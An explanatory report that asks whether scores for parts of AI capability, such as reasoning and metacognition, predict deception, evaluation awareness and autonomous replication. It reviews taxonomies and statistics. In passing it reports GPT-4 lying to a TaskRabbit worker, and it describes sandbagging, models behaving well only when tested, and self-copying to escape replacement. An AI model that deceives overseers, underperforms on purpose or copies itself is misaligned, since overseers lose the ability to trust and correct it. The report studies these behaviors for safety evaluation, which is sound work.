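# Which components of AI capability predict dangerous behavior in evaluations

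## What a capability is, and what it means to predict dangerous behavior

Developers and government institutes use benchmarks to measure differences in what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions scored by the share a model answers correctly. Safety testing concentrates on frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this loose term for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. These models also go through tests for behavior that could weaken human control over them, such as lying to the people who oversee them or copying themselves to other computers.

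Tests of that sort are slow to build, and a model that behaves well in one may behave differently elsewhere. Some researchers have therefore looked for a faster way to predict danger. If intelligence has parts, one part, such as reasoning or the ability to monitor one's own thinking, may make a model dangerous, and testers could use a score for that part to predict dangerous behavior. It is unclear whether any such score would improve on predictions based on a model's overall ability alone.

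### Capability and propensity

Safety researchers mostly talk about capabilities rather than "intelligence". *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), explains that a system that can plan, manipulate or deceive poses the same risk whether or not anyone grants that it truly understands what it is doing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is how readily a model does something it is able to do. In their example, a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains has the capability but not the propensity.

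It is hard to test what a model could do "if it tried". A test records performance on one occasion, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates from competence, the underlying possession of the capability. A high score is decent evidence of competence, provided the answers did not leak into the training data. A low score is harder to interpret, because the prompt may have been poor, the model may have lacked a tool it needed, or it may have been sandbagging (deliberately scoring below its ability). *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organization that tests AI agents, in which changing how a model was prompted and equipped affected results on some tasks much more than switching between model versions did. "Capability" here therefore means what a model can do when testers have properly prompted and equipped it to try.

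Tendencies also affect scores that seem to measure only ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that even with strong communication skills, a system with little tendency to manipulate will do worse at persuasion tasks. They and others have begun to build formal models that combine ability and tendency in one prediction.

### The three target behaviors

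Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is operating in. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, is the part that matters most to testers, because a model with this ability could behave well only when observed.

Bengio and colleagues define deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others. For example, a car dealer deceives customers by turning back odometers, but not by misreading one.

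Autonomous replication is a model creating working copies of itself, or of another model, without human help. To do this, it has to pay for computers, install the model files on them and repair the copy when something breaks.

These behaviors mix capability and propensity in different proportions. Situational awareness is mostly knowledge, so it is closer to a capability. Deception requires the skill to mislead and some readiness to use it, and the literature is inconsistent about which of these it means. Bengio and colleagues, for example, list deception in a table of capabilities but define it as a behavior. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also requires a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. By that standard, a model that says something false because it has the facts wrong is not being deceptive, but a tester who sees only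 the outputs cannot always tell the difference. In one fairly clear case from the paper, GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, claimed to have a vision impairment to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to help it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out.

A component score that predicts how convincingly a model can lie might not help predict how often it will lie. Ability and readiness are not enough for serious harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, losing control of an AI system also requires a deployment environment that gives the system the access and the opportunity.

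### Three candidate predictors

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* contrasts quick intuition with slow deliberation. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) applies this contrast to machines and adds metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own knowledge and thinking. The three resulting parts are pattern recognition, which people use to recognize a face; symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules step by step, as in long division; and metacognition, which readers use when they notice that the last page made no sense and go back to it. Published taxonomies divide intelligence more finely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports an objection to the basic contrast by the psychologists Keren and Schul, that the supposed marks of each system don't always occur together in experiments, since a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow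 yet automatic.

Any of the three could plausibly make a model dangerous. Pattern recognition could help it recognize a test question by its style. Reasoning could help it connect the steps of a replication attempt. Metacognition could help it keep track of a lie or recover from its own mistakes during a long task, though *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) finds that current systems lack the latter ability. But *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) argues that improving metacognition makes AI safer and less likely to end up with goals that conflict with its users'. Since both views of metacognition are plausible, its effect is worth measuring.

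A component that predicted dangerous behavior would be useful to developers. If its score rose before the behavior appeared, they would get an earlier warning. It might also be cheaper to test, because a realistic replication trial needs isolated servers and people to watch them, whereas a component test could be a batch of questions. Many developers also publish safety frameworks that tie extra safeguards to capability thresholds, and they could set those thresholds on the component that predicts the danger. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) surveyed the field and found few tests of specific capabilities with strong predictive power. But if a general capability score gives the same warning, the component test is an unnecessary expense.

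### How to measure a prediction

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, to 1, where both always rise together. Studies of AI models often use Spearman's version, which compares only the order in which two tests rank the models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites a correlation of about 0.82 between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing, and treats anything below 0.40 as low.

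Their study also shows how researchers calculate a general capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks and found the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for 71% of the variation. Each model's position on that dimension is its capability score. They then correlated this score with results on benchmarks that carry a safety label. For MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 0.79, nearly as high as the one between the two entrance exams. A developer could raise that "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. They also found it hard to guess beforehand which safety benchmarks would correlate strongly with capability, so it may also be hard to guess which component is the dangerous one.

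For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two of six models deceived an evaluator and four did not. Pairing each deceptive model with each honest one gives eight pairs. If a metacognition test scores the deceptive model higher in six of them, the test's AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. When the behavior is rare, most alarms can be false even if the AUROC is high. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive runs and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If one run in a thousand is deceptive, the detector raises 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones in 100,000 runs.

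Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a separate outcome that nobody used in making the score. A driving theory test has predictive validity if people who pass go on to have fewer accidents. The outcome needs to be separate because a test can resemble the behavior without forecasting it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a questionnaire in which a model reads that its replacement arrives tomorrow and that it has the means to copy itself in secret, then answers whether it will do so. An agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, would instead receive lunch plans, policy documents and file listings, with the replacement mentioned in one cheerful email. They argue that the questionnaire answer is unlikely to represent what the agent would do, though they call their evidence preliminary.

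Incremental validity is how much a score improves a prediction when a simpler score is already known. Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many?* by hiding one benchmark at a time on a public leaderboard and predicting it from the others. For benchmarks of economically valuable work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and a three-factor description explained 81%. The gain was statistically significant with the best-fitting prediction methods, but with another family of methods the three-factor description predicted worse than the average.

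Partial correlation puts the same idea into one number. It is the correlation that remains between two things after removing what a third thing explains in each. Take an invented case. Across a set of models, a component score correlates 0.75 with a dangerous behavior, which looks impressive. General capability correlates 0.80 with the behavior, and the component and general capability correlate 0.90 with each other. If the component were linked to the behavior only through general capability, its correlation with the behavior would be 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72. The observed 0.75 is barely higher. Dividing the difference by the variation that general capability leaves unexplained gives the partial correlation:

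(0.75 − 0.72) / √(0.19 × 0.36) ≈ 0.11

Here 0.19 is 1 − 0.90² and 0.36 is 1 − 0.80². General capability alone explains 64.0% of the variation in the behavior, and adding the component raises that to 64.5%. With 30 models, the 95% interval around the partial correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.26 to 0.46, so the data don't show whether the relationship is positive or negative. The result depends heavily on how strongly the two predictors correlate. If they had correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.90, the same 0.75 correlation between the component and the behavior would have left a partial correlation of 0.56, and the component would have been well worth testing.

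A component may help cause a behavior even if its partial correlation with that behavior is small. Metacognition might be what lets a model deceive, but if every model with more metacognition also has more of every other capability, comparing scores across models cannot isolate its effect. The general score may also include tests of the component. If it does, controlling for it removes part of the effect being studied. A noisy general score can instead make the component's role look larger than it is, because it only partly controls for general ability and the rest of that ability's effect is attributed to the component.

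### Two traps in comparing models

Models from one family are not independent data points, because developers train many models from a shared base and these tend to have the same strengths and quirks. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), 21 models with the same architecture fell into six unrelated groups. A study that treats them as 21 independent data points will report far too much certainty. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) resample whole families when they compute margins of error, so their 53 models count as 31 families. Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) separated the effect of language family from that of individual languages in a correlation between two grammatical features. The correlation at the level of individual languages was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98.

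*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models that generate text differently were less likely to fail together, even after controlling for an estimate of their shared lineage. The partial correlation was about −0.27 across pairs of 30 models.

The other problem is that newer models score higher on nearly every test, so almost any component will appear to predict almost any dangerous behavior that has also become more common over time. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading capability factor. Release timing and model scale, without any test scores, predicted 46% of the differences on the hidden economic benchmarks. Kearns (2026) warns in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a factor extracted from benchmark scores can easily turn out to be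 a proxy for model scale.

Researchers can subtract the trend by adjusting scores for release date. When Zhu did this for every benchmark, the leading factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval around that change ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are better partly for reasons that testers want to measure. Comparing only models from the same few months avoids that loss but leaves fewer models to compare. Testers can avoid both problems by running a single model with and without thinking mode, a setting in which it writes out reasoning before it answers. This keeps the model's ancestry and release date fixed, but not its general capability, since thinking mode tends to raise scores on many other tests as well.

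## Taxonomies that split intelligence into components

To test whether a component predicts deception, researchers need a list of components and a way to score models on each one. Several groups have published such lists, but the lists differ in length and, more importantly for predicting danger, in where they place the same ability. Planning is part of reasoning in one list and separate from it in another, so a finding that "reasoning predicts replication" could mean two different things.

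### Where the three-part split comes from

The split into pattern recognition, symbolic reasoning and metacognition combines dual-process theory from psychology with an old dispute in computer science. Dual-process theory, which Kahneman describes, distinguishes fast thinking from slow thinking. The dispute was over how to build an intelligent machine. From the 1950s, one camp wrote symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to explicit statements. A medical program might contain the rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis. The other camp built neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connection strengths, so nobody has to write the rules.

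Symbolic programs could justify every step but tended to fail when a case didn't fit their rules. Neural networks handled messy input such as photographs much better, but critics doubted that they understood it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, cite the psychologist Gary Marcus, who called such learning "superficial" because tiny changes to an image can make a network mislabel it. Anyone who knew both literatures could match neural networks to the fast system and symbolic programs to the slow one. Metacognition then determines whether a quick answer is good enough or a problem needs more work.

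Current language models are neural networks throughout, yet in thinking mode they write out steps much as a slow reasoner would. The split between pattern matching and reasoning therefore no longer matches two kinds of machinery, and testers have to find it in behavior, if it exists at all. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, partly keeps this distinction by stating that automatic pattern matching would typically not count as reasoning. But it also defines fluid reasoning, which it places under problem solving, as identifying patterns and applying them to new problems. Its categories concern what a system can accomplish, not how it does so, and a tester who sees only a correct answer cannot tell whether inference or pattern matching produced it.

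### Domains from human test scores

Psychologists found many of the parts of human intelligence by factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at number series are usually good at matrix puzzles too, but only slightly better than average at vocabulary, the first two tests probably draw on an ability that the third does not. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges a century of these results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory in the middle, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests now follow CHC theory.

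*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental skills at least match a well-educated adult's in breadth and strength. One standard version of CHC has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones and forms ten machine domains from the rest: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each domain is worth 10 points, so a perfect score is 100%.

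GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points, mathematics from 4 to 10 and auditory processing from 0 to 6, which together account for 19 of the 30 points gained. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage because neither could keep what it learned from one day to the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues provide task descriptions with examples rather than a conventional benchmark. A grader tests a model on the tasks by hand, with the help of the best tests available at the time. In one example, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, Mary takes the can to the cashier, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mold. This tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Another example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback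 on each attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different scores.

The weights matter for safety because planning is worth only 1 point out of 100 and theory of mind 2, so a model could lose both abilities and its total would fall by only 3 points. The authors weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, but they call this one of many possible schemes and recommend reporting the whole profile. They point out that a model with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues for an overall score that rewards adequacy in every domain. The choice of formula can change the total substantially. GPT-5 scores zero in one domain, so its total would be zero under the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

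A model can sometimes work around a weak domain and still show behavior that seems to require strength in it. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model without long-term memory can keep an entire codebase in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. The researchers expect these workarounds to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Even so, before using a score of zero on memory storage to rule out long autonomous projects, an evaluator would have to check that notes and search tools couldn't fill the gap.

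As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition listed only those two scores, so no newer model has an official profile. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-authored the definition, forecast a 50% chance that a model would reach 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Two profiles are far too few for a meaningful correlation, because any domain in which the two models' scores differ will correlate perfectly with any behavior in which the models differ.

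### Faculties from cognitive science

Burnell and colleagues started from a wider range of research, including brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. They list eight basic faculties:

- **Perception:** extracting and processing information from the senses or from text
- **Generation:** producing outputs such as speech, text and computer actions
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters for the task
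- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles
- **Metacognition:** knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- **Executive functions:** planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. The authors present all ten as a hypothesis about what a capable and general system needs.

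Their account of metacognition is more detailed than the one in the three-part split. Metacognitive knowledge is what a system knows about its own limits and tendencies. Monitoring includes noticing errors and estimating confidence. For example, a model that says it is 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time. Control means acting on that information, for instance by changing a strategy that isn't working. The boundaries are still loose. The authors say metacognitive knowledge could count as a special case of world knowledge, and that some researchers treat metacognitive control as an executive function.

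The proposed method for measuring the faculties has three stages. First, testers give a system a broad set of tasks aimed at particular abilities. They keep the tasks private so that the answers can't leak into training data, and have a third party check the results. Next, a large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the share of people the system beats on each faculty. If a model beat 620 of 1,000 adults on the planning tasks, it would be at the 62nd percentile for planning.

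Burnell and colleagues have not yet published such a profile for a real system. Their three example profiles are hypothetical, and good tests did not exist for several faculties when they wrote. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) list learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the five faculties where tests are most lacking. Two of the three most discussed candidate predictors of danger, metacognition and the ability to model other minds, are therefore among the hardest to score. To fill the gaps, DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, with $200,000 in prizes.

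zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games that won the prize for executive functions. In one game, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a "critical mistake", but then wrote that it had to finish what it had started and kept building. In DeepMind's terms, the model monitored its error but did not act on it, which suggests that a model can have the first ability without the second, at least in one game. zxsimon acknowledges that the benchmark has limits, since decades of research connect human cognitive tests with success at work but little comparable evidence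 exists for language models.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But a question about a historical event no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. The same model could have different component scores with different software around it, so a study of dangerous behavior would need to test both the components and the behavior with the same setup.

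### Levels of competence

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released nine AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. Three of them (vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence) concern seeing and acting in the physical world. The others are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (together with critical thinking) and knowledge (together with learning and memory). Each indicator is a five-level scale, from problems that AI has already solved at level 1 to every aspect of the corresponding human ability at level 5. Experts rated the AI of the time at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

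The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes a method that combines benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and uses expert judgment to cover abilities that lack good tests. The scales don't always agree. For example, the OECD places critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale but critical thinking at level 5 of the language scale.

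The OECD indicators rate the state of the art across all kinds of AI, from robots to language models, and any particular system may lack some of the abilities at the rated level. They therefore give no score for an individual model that researchers could compare with that model's dangerous behavior. The ratings are also old, since experts finalized them in November 2024. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but the project's page in June 2026 announced no revised ratings. In May 2026, the OECD (2026) did publish a measure of how exposed different occupations are to AI, built from the same nine indicators.

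A typology posted on an online AI safety forum also uses levels, but of a different kind. It treats intelligence as how effectively a system achieves its goals, and separates this from how the system processes information. The lowest band covers reliable performance in narrow settings, such as following a checklist. The middle band adds abstraction, planning and solving problems across different contexts. The top band covers reflection, social competence and action over long periods, including knowing how far to trust one's own answers and learning that accumulates over years. The author developed these bands from earlier theories, using ChatGPT and Gemini to help with searching and reasoning. The typology includes examples for each level but no test for assigning a model to one.

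### Where planning, self-knowledge and long projects fit

The table shows where each scheme places four abilities that matter for deception and autonomous replication.

| Taxonomy | Planning | Social cognition | Self-knowledge | Long-horizon action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues | Executive functions | A composite faculty, which includes deception and persuasion | Metacognition | No separate faculty; the authors expect it to suffer if planning is weak |
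| Ten domains, Hendrycks and colleagues | On-the-spot reasoning (1 point of 100) | Mainly theory of mind, inside on-the-spot reasoning (2 points) | No separate entry; avoiding hallucinations is the nearest (4 points) | No separate entry |
| Nine indicators, OECD | No separate indicator | Social interaction | Metacognition and critical thinking | No separate indicator |
| Forum typology | Middle band | Top band | Top band | Top band, as a level of its own |

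Suppose a study found that models with high reasoning scores deceive more often. The reasoning score used by Hendrycks and colleagues includes some theory of mind and planning, so the result might come from the models' understanding of what the victim believes. Under DeepMind's taxonomy, theory of mind and planning would have separate scores and the reasoning score would mostly reflect logic and inference, so the same result might come from those abilities instead. Replacing one taxonomy's reasoning test with the other's could make the relationship disappear without any change in the models.

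The last column, long-horizon action, is the emptiest, although it is probably the closest of the four to autonomous replication, which involves a long series of steps and repairs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) traces the absence of autonomous agency from the CHC-based definition to that definition's origin in human ability tests. Those tests are short, and an examiner sets each task. Burnell and colleagues list abilities that should help with long-horizon action, including maintaining goals and remembering to carry out a planned action later. They add that researchers still have to show how a weakness in any faculty affects real-world performance.

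### What the taxonomists say about danger

Burnell and colleagues define deception as the ability to pursue a goal by misleading others about what one intends or does, and remark that it "could be considered a harmful capability depending on the context". They say that safety will depend heavily on propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks, and leave a full account of those to other work. They don't say that a high score on any faculty makes a system dangerous, and they report no test of whether any faculty predicts harm.

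Hendrycks and colleagues treat danger separately from their score. They list several strategically important types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce pathogens that could cause a pandemic. "Self-Sustaining AI", the closest to autonomous replication, could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. If such a system can arrive before AGI, a low total score doesn't guarantee safety. They don't say which domains a self-sustaining system would need, and they don't test this.

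The OECD expects its levels to help policymakers see where AI performance may raise ethical or safety concerns, such as autonomy in warfare or health care. It also suggests that where AI has not reached level 5, governments can weigh the risks people associate with AGI against evidence about what AI can do. The OECD has not checked the levels against any record of harm.

The forum typology makes much more specific claims. It says that deceptive behavior requires metacognition, because a deceiver has to model its own outputs, estimate uncertainty and choose a strategy to suit the situation. It also says that long-term power-seeking requires competence over long horizons, including memory that persists between episodes. Finally, it suggests that failures may follow the transitions between levels more closely than they follow performance scores or model size. If so, knowing a model's level would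 improve a prediction based on general capability. These claims are all hypotheses, since the post contains no data on any of them.

The deception claim says only that metacognition is necessary, and a necessary ability can be a poor predictor. Take an invented set of 40 models, of which 10 lack metacognition and never deceive. Of the other 30, 6 deceive and 24 don't. A test that records only whether a model has metacognition would clear the first 10 correctly. To find its AUROC, pair each of the 6 deceivers with each of the 34 honest models and count ties as half:

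(6 × 10 + ½ × 6 × 24) / (6 × 34) = 132 / 204 ≈ 0.65

This is only modestly better than guessing. Among the 30 models that have metacognition, the AUROC is 0.5 because the test gives them all the same result. As models improve and more of them pass, the test becomes less useful. If the 10 models without metacognition are also the 10 weakest overall, a general capability score would rule them out as dangerous just as well.

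The taxonomies also disagree about which ability deception needs. DeepMind's framework places deception among social skills, next to theory of mind, which suggests that it mainly requires a good model of the victim. A liar plausibly needs both that model and some self-monitoring, but a study could compare scores for the two to see which adds more to predictions of deception. GPT-4 is a reason for caution about either answer. It told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment, yet it scores 0 for theory of mind and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning as a whole on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. A score of 0 may mean only that a model is unreliable on those tasks, not that it lacks the ability entirely, but using that score to rule out deception would still have been wrong.

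The claim about power-seeking is less likely to be wrong, but partly because of its wording, since *long-term* power-seeking requires competence over long periods almost by definition. It would be more useful to know how long a horizon a model needs before it can do serious harm, which the typology doesn't specify.

### The strange-intelligence objection

All of these schemes are based to some extent on human psychology. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", with combinations of strengths and weaknesses that people don't have. It may be far better than any human at one task and fail at another that a child could do, sometimes within the same domain.

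They propose defining intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. Because there are very many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to group or weight them, any single score for general intelligence is partly arbitrary. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will give it a quite different score. They think people tend to overlook this because humans treat their own pattern of abilities as the standard. Humans find language easy and abstract logic hard, and can hold very little in working memory, but another kind of mind need not share that pattern.

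Solving the puzzles in an IQ test may go along with wider abilities in people, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this gives no reason to expect the same connection in a machine. This is the part of their argument that matters most for component tests. Their main illustration is image classifiers that people can fool with changes too small to see. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to features in the images that humans can't detect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to the view, held by many critics, that the errors proved the classifiers had learned nothing real. A competent system that works in an unfamiliar way can make strange errors, much as people who can see are still fooled by optical illusions. They conclude that neither success nor failure on one kind of task supports a judgment about a system's general abilities.

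The taxonomists concede much of this. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't be relevant to machines and that machines will have abilities people lack, such as perception by lidar, which senses distance with lasers. They call their taxonomy a starting point and expect to revise it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote a few months before Chilson and Schwitzgebel, warn, however, that people may wrongly conclude that intelligence is too jagged to understand systematically, because models use strengths in one area to cover weaknesses in another. The OECD defends measuring AI against human abilities on practical grounds, since those abilities change slowly and a scale based on them should stay usable while AI changes quickly.

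These replies work well if the aim is to compare machines with people. An employer who wants to know whether AI can do a job has good reason to ask about human abilities, however the machine achieves its results. But to predict dangerous behavior, a component must vary between models and affect what they do, and a category familiar from psychology may do neither.

The objection also has a weak point, because it depends on abilities being loosely connected, which researchers can measure. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, a single dimension accounted for most of the differences, so models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. This suggests that machine abilities are less scattered than the word "strange" implies, at least on benchmark tasks. But it doesn't support the human categories, because if nearly everything rises together, a test labeled "planning"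 may be measuring general ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing planning with tasks such as scheduling a 14-day trip to three European cities, with a fixed number of days in each, a limited set of direct flights and a friend to meet in Bucharest. A model may have seen thousands of similar puzzles in training and not need to work the itinerary out as a person would. To catch models that have learned the test, they recommend rewording questions and trying similar but distinct ones. A model that still succeeds can solve that kind of puzzle, but nobody can tell from its score whether it could also plan the steps of copying itself to another computer until someone has compared performance on the two tasks.

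## Whether the components separate in benchmark scores

Researchers can check whether two tests measure different abilities by giving both to many models. If the models that plan trips well nearly always do well at mathematics too, a planning score adds little to a mathematics score. If the two tests rank the models differently, planning may be a separate component, and its score could help predict something that the mathematics score does not. Several groups have made such comparisons since 2023, usually with a few dozen models. In all of their data, one dimension accounts for a large part of the differences between models, but the groups disagree about how much reliable structure remains after accounting for it.

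### From a table of scores to factors

The studies start with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Some benchmarks are harder than others, so researchers standardize each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Next, they calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.

Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the weighted sum of the benchmark columns that varies most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as benchmarks. A principal component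 is a direction in the data rather than a part of intelligence like those in the taxonomies, so "dimension" is a less confusing word for it.

Take three invented tests, of pattern recognition, reasoning and metacognition, and suppose that each pair correlates at 0.8. The tests are interchangeable as far as the numbers go, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

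The 6 is there because each of the three pairs counts twice. Three standardized tests have a total variance of 3, so the first dimension accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of it. The other two dimensions have eigenvalues of 0.2 and account for about 7% each. One number per model would therefore replace the three scores with little loss of information. If the tests correlated at only 0.5, the first dimension would still account for 67% of the variance.

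Factor analysis starts from the same correlations but assumes that each score has a part it shares with other tests and a part of its own, which includes noise. A test's loading is the strength of its link to a shared factor. In the example, a single factor with a loading of 0.89 on every test reproduces all the correlations, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. That factor accounts for 80% of the variance. PCA gives 87% for the same table because it doesn't separate out the part unique to each test.

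Researchers who use two or more factors also have to choose how to describe them. They can rotate the factors, which is like redrawing the grid on a map so that the towns' coordinates change but their locations don't. They might describe a set of models by a large general factor and a small contrast between reasoning and comprehension, or by correlated reasoning and comprehension factors. Both descriptions can fit the scores equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that a model contains a separate mechanism for reasoning.

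### Three factors in 2023

The first well-known factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors. It used published results for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. The group chose the number of factors by the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, language modeling (predicting the next piece of text) for 31% and reasoning for 17%.

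The three factors correlated with one another, most strongly comprehension and reasoning, at 0.51. But models with instruction tuning, which is training to follow users' requests, tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modeling. A single underlying ability would not easily explain that difference. Burnell and colleagues concluded that language model capabilities are not monolithic.

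The 2023 data are weaker than this conclusion suggests. The three-factor description fitted the scores poorly, which the researchers expected with so few models. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave nearly the same factors. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models. Their reasoning scores were 3.58 and 3.11, the next best model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models scored below zero. Those two models account for 78% of the variation in the reasoning scores, so the factor may mostly reflect something OpenAI did to them. Three of the four tasks that define the language modeling factor share an unusual scoring method, which measures how well a model predicts text instead of whether it answers correctly.

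Three factors are also compatible with one dominant dimension. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the arithmetic of the worked example, their first dimension accounts for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that divides this shared variance among three factors.

### How much one dimension holds

All of those models date from January 2023 or earlier, before thinking modes. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Many scores were missing, but 19 models had results on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first dimension accounted for 90% of the variance and the second for 7%. In human intelligence tests, the first dimension typically accounts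 for 40–60%.

Part of the 90% comes from the release-date trend. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%. The share also fell over time, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven from the following six months. On four benchmarks, it fell to 64% for models released after September 2024, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers beginning to specialize, after a period in which they had all trained larger networks on more data.

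The 64% figure comes from four models, too few for any significance test. The drop from 92% to 77% is better supported but has another possible explanation. Correlations shrink when the models in a sample are similar in ability, and by 2024 many models scored near the top of the older benchmarks, which left less variation for any dimension to explain.

After removing the first dimension, Krakauer found that competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. School arithmetic and graduate science correlated at −0.80. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which improving one ability weakens another.

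That interpretation is doubtful because removing the first dimension is enough to produce negative correlations. In the worked example, it leaves every pair of tests correlated at −0.5, even though no ability there reduces another. With five equally correlated benchmarks, the remaining correlations would all be −0.25, and Krakauer found an average of −0.24. The two positively correlated pairs are better evidence of structure because this effect pushes correlations toward negative values. But one pair consists of the two hardest benchmarks and the other of two easier ones, so the correlations might reflect difficulty rather than type of ability.

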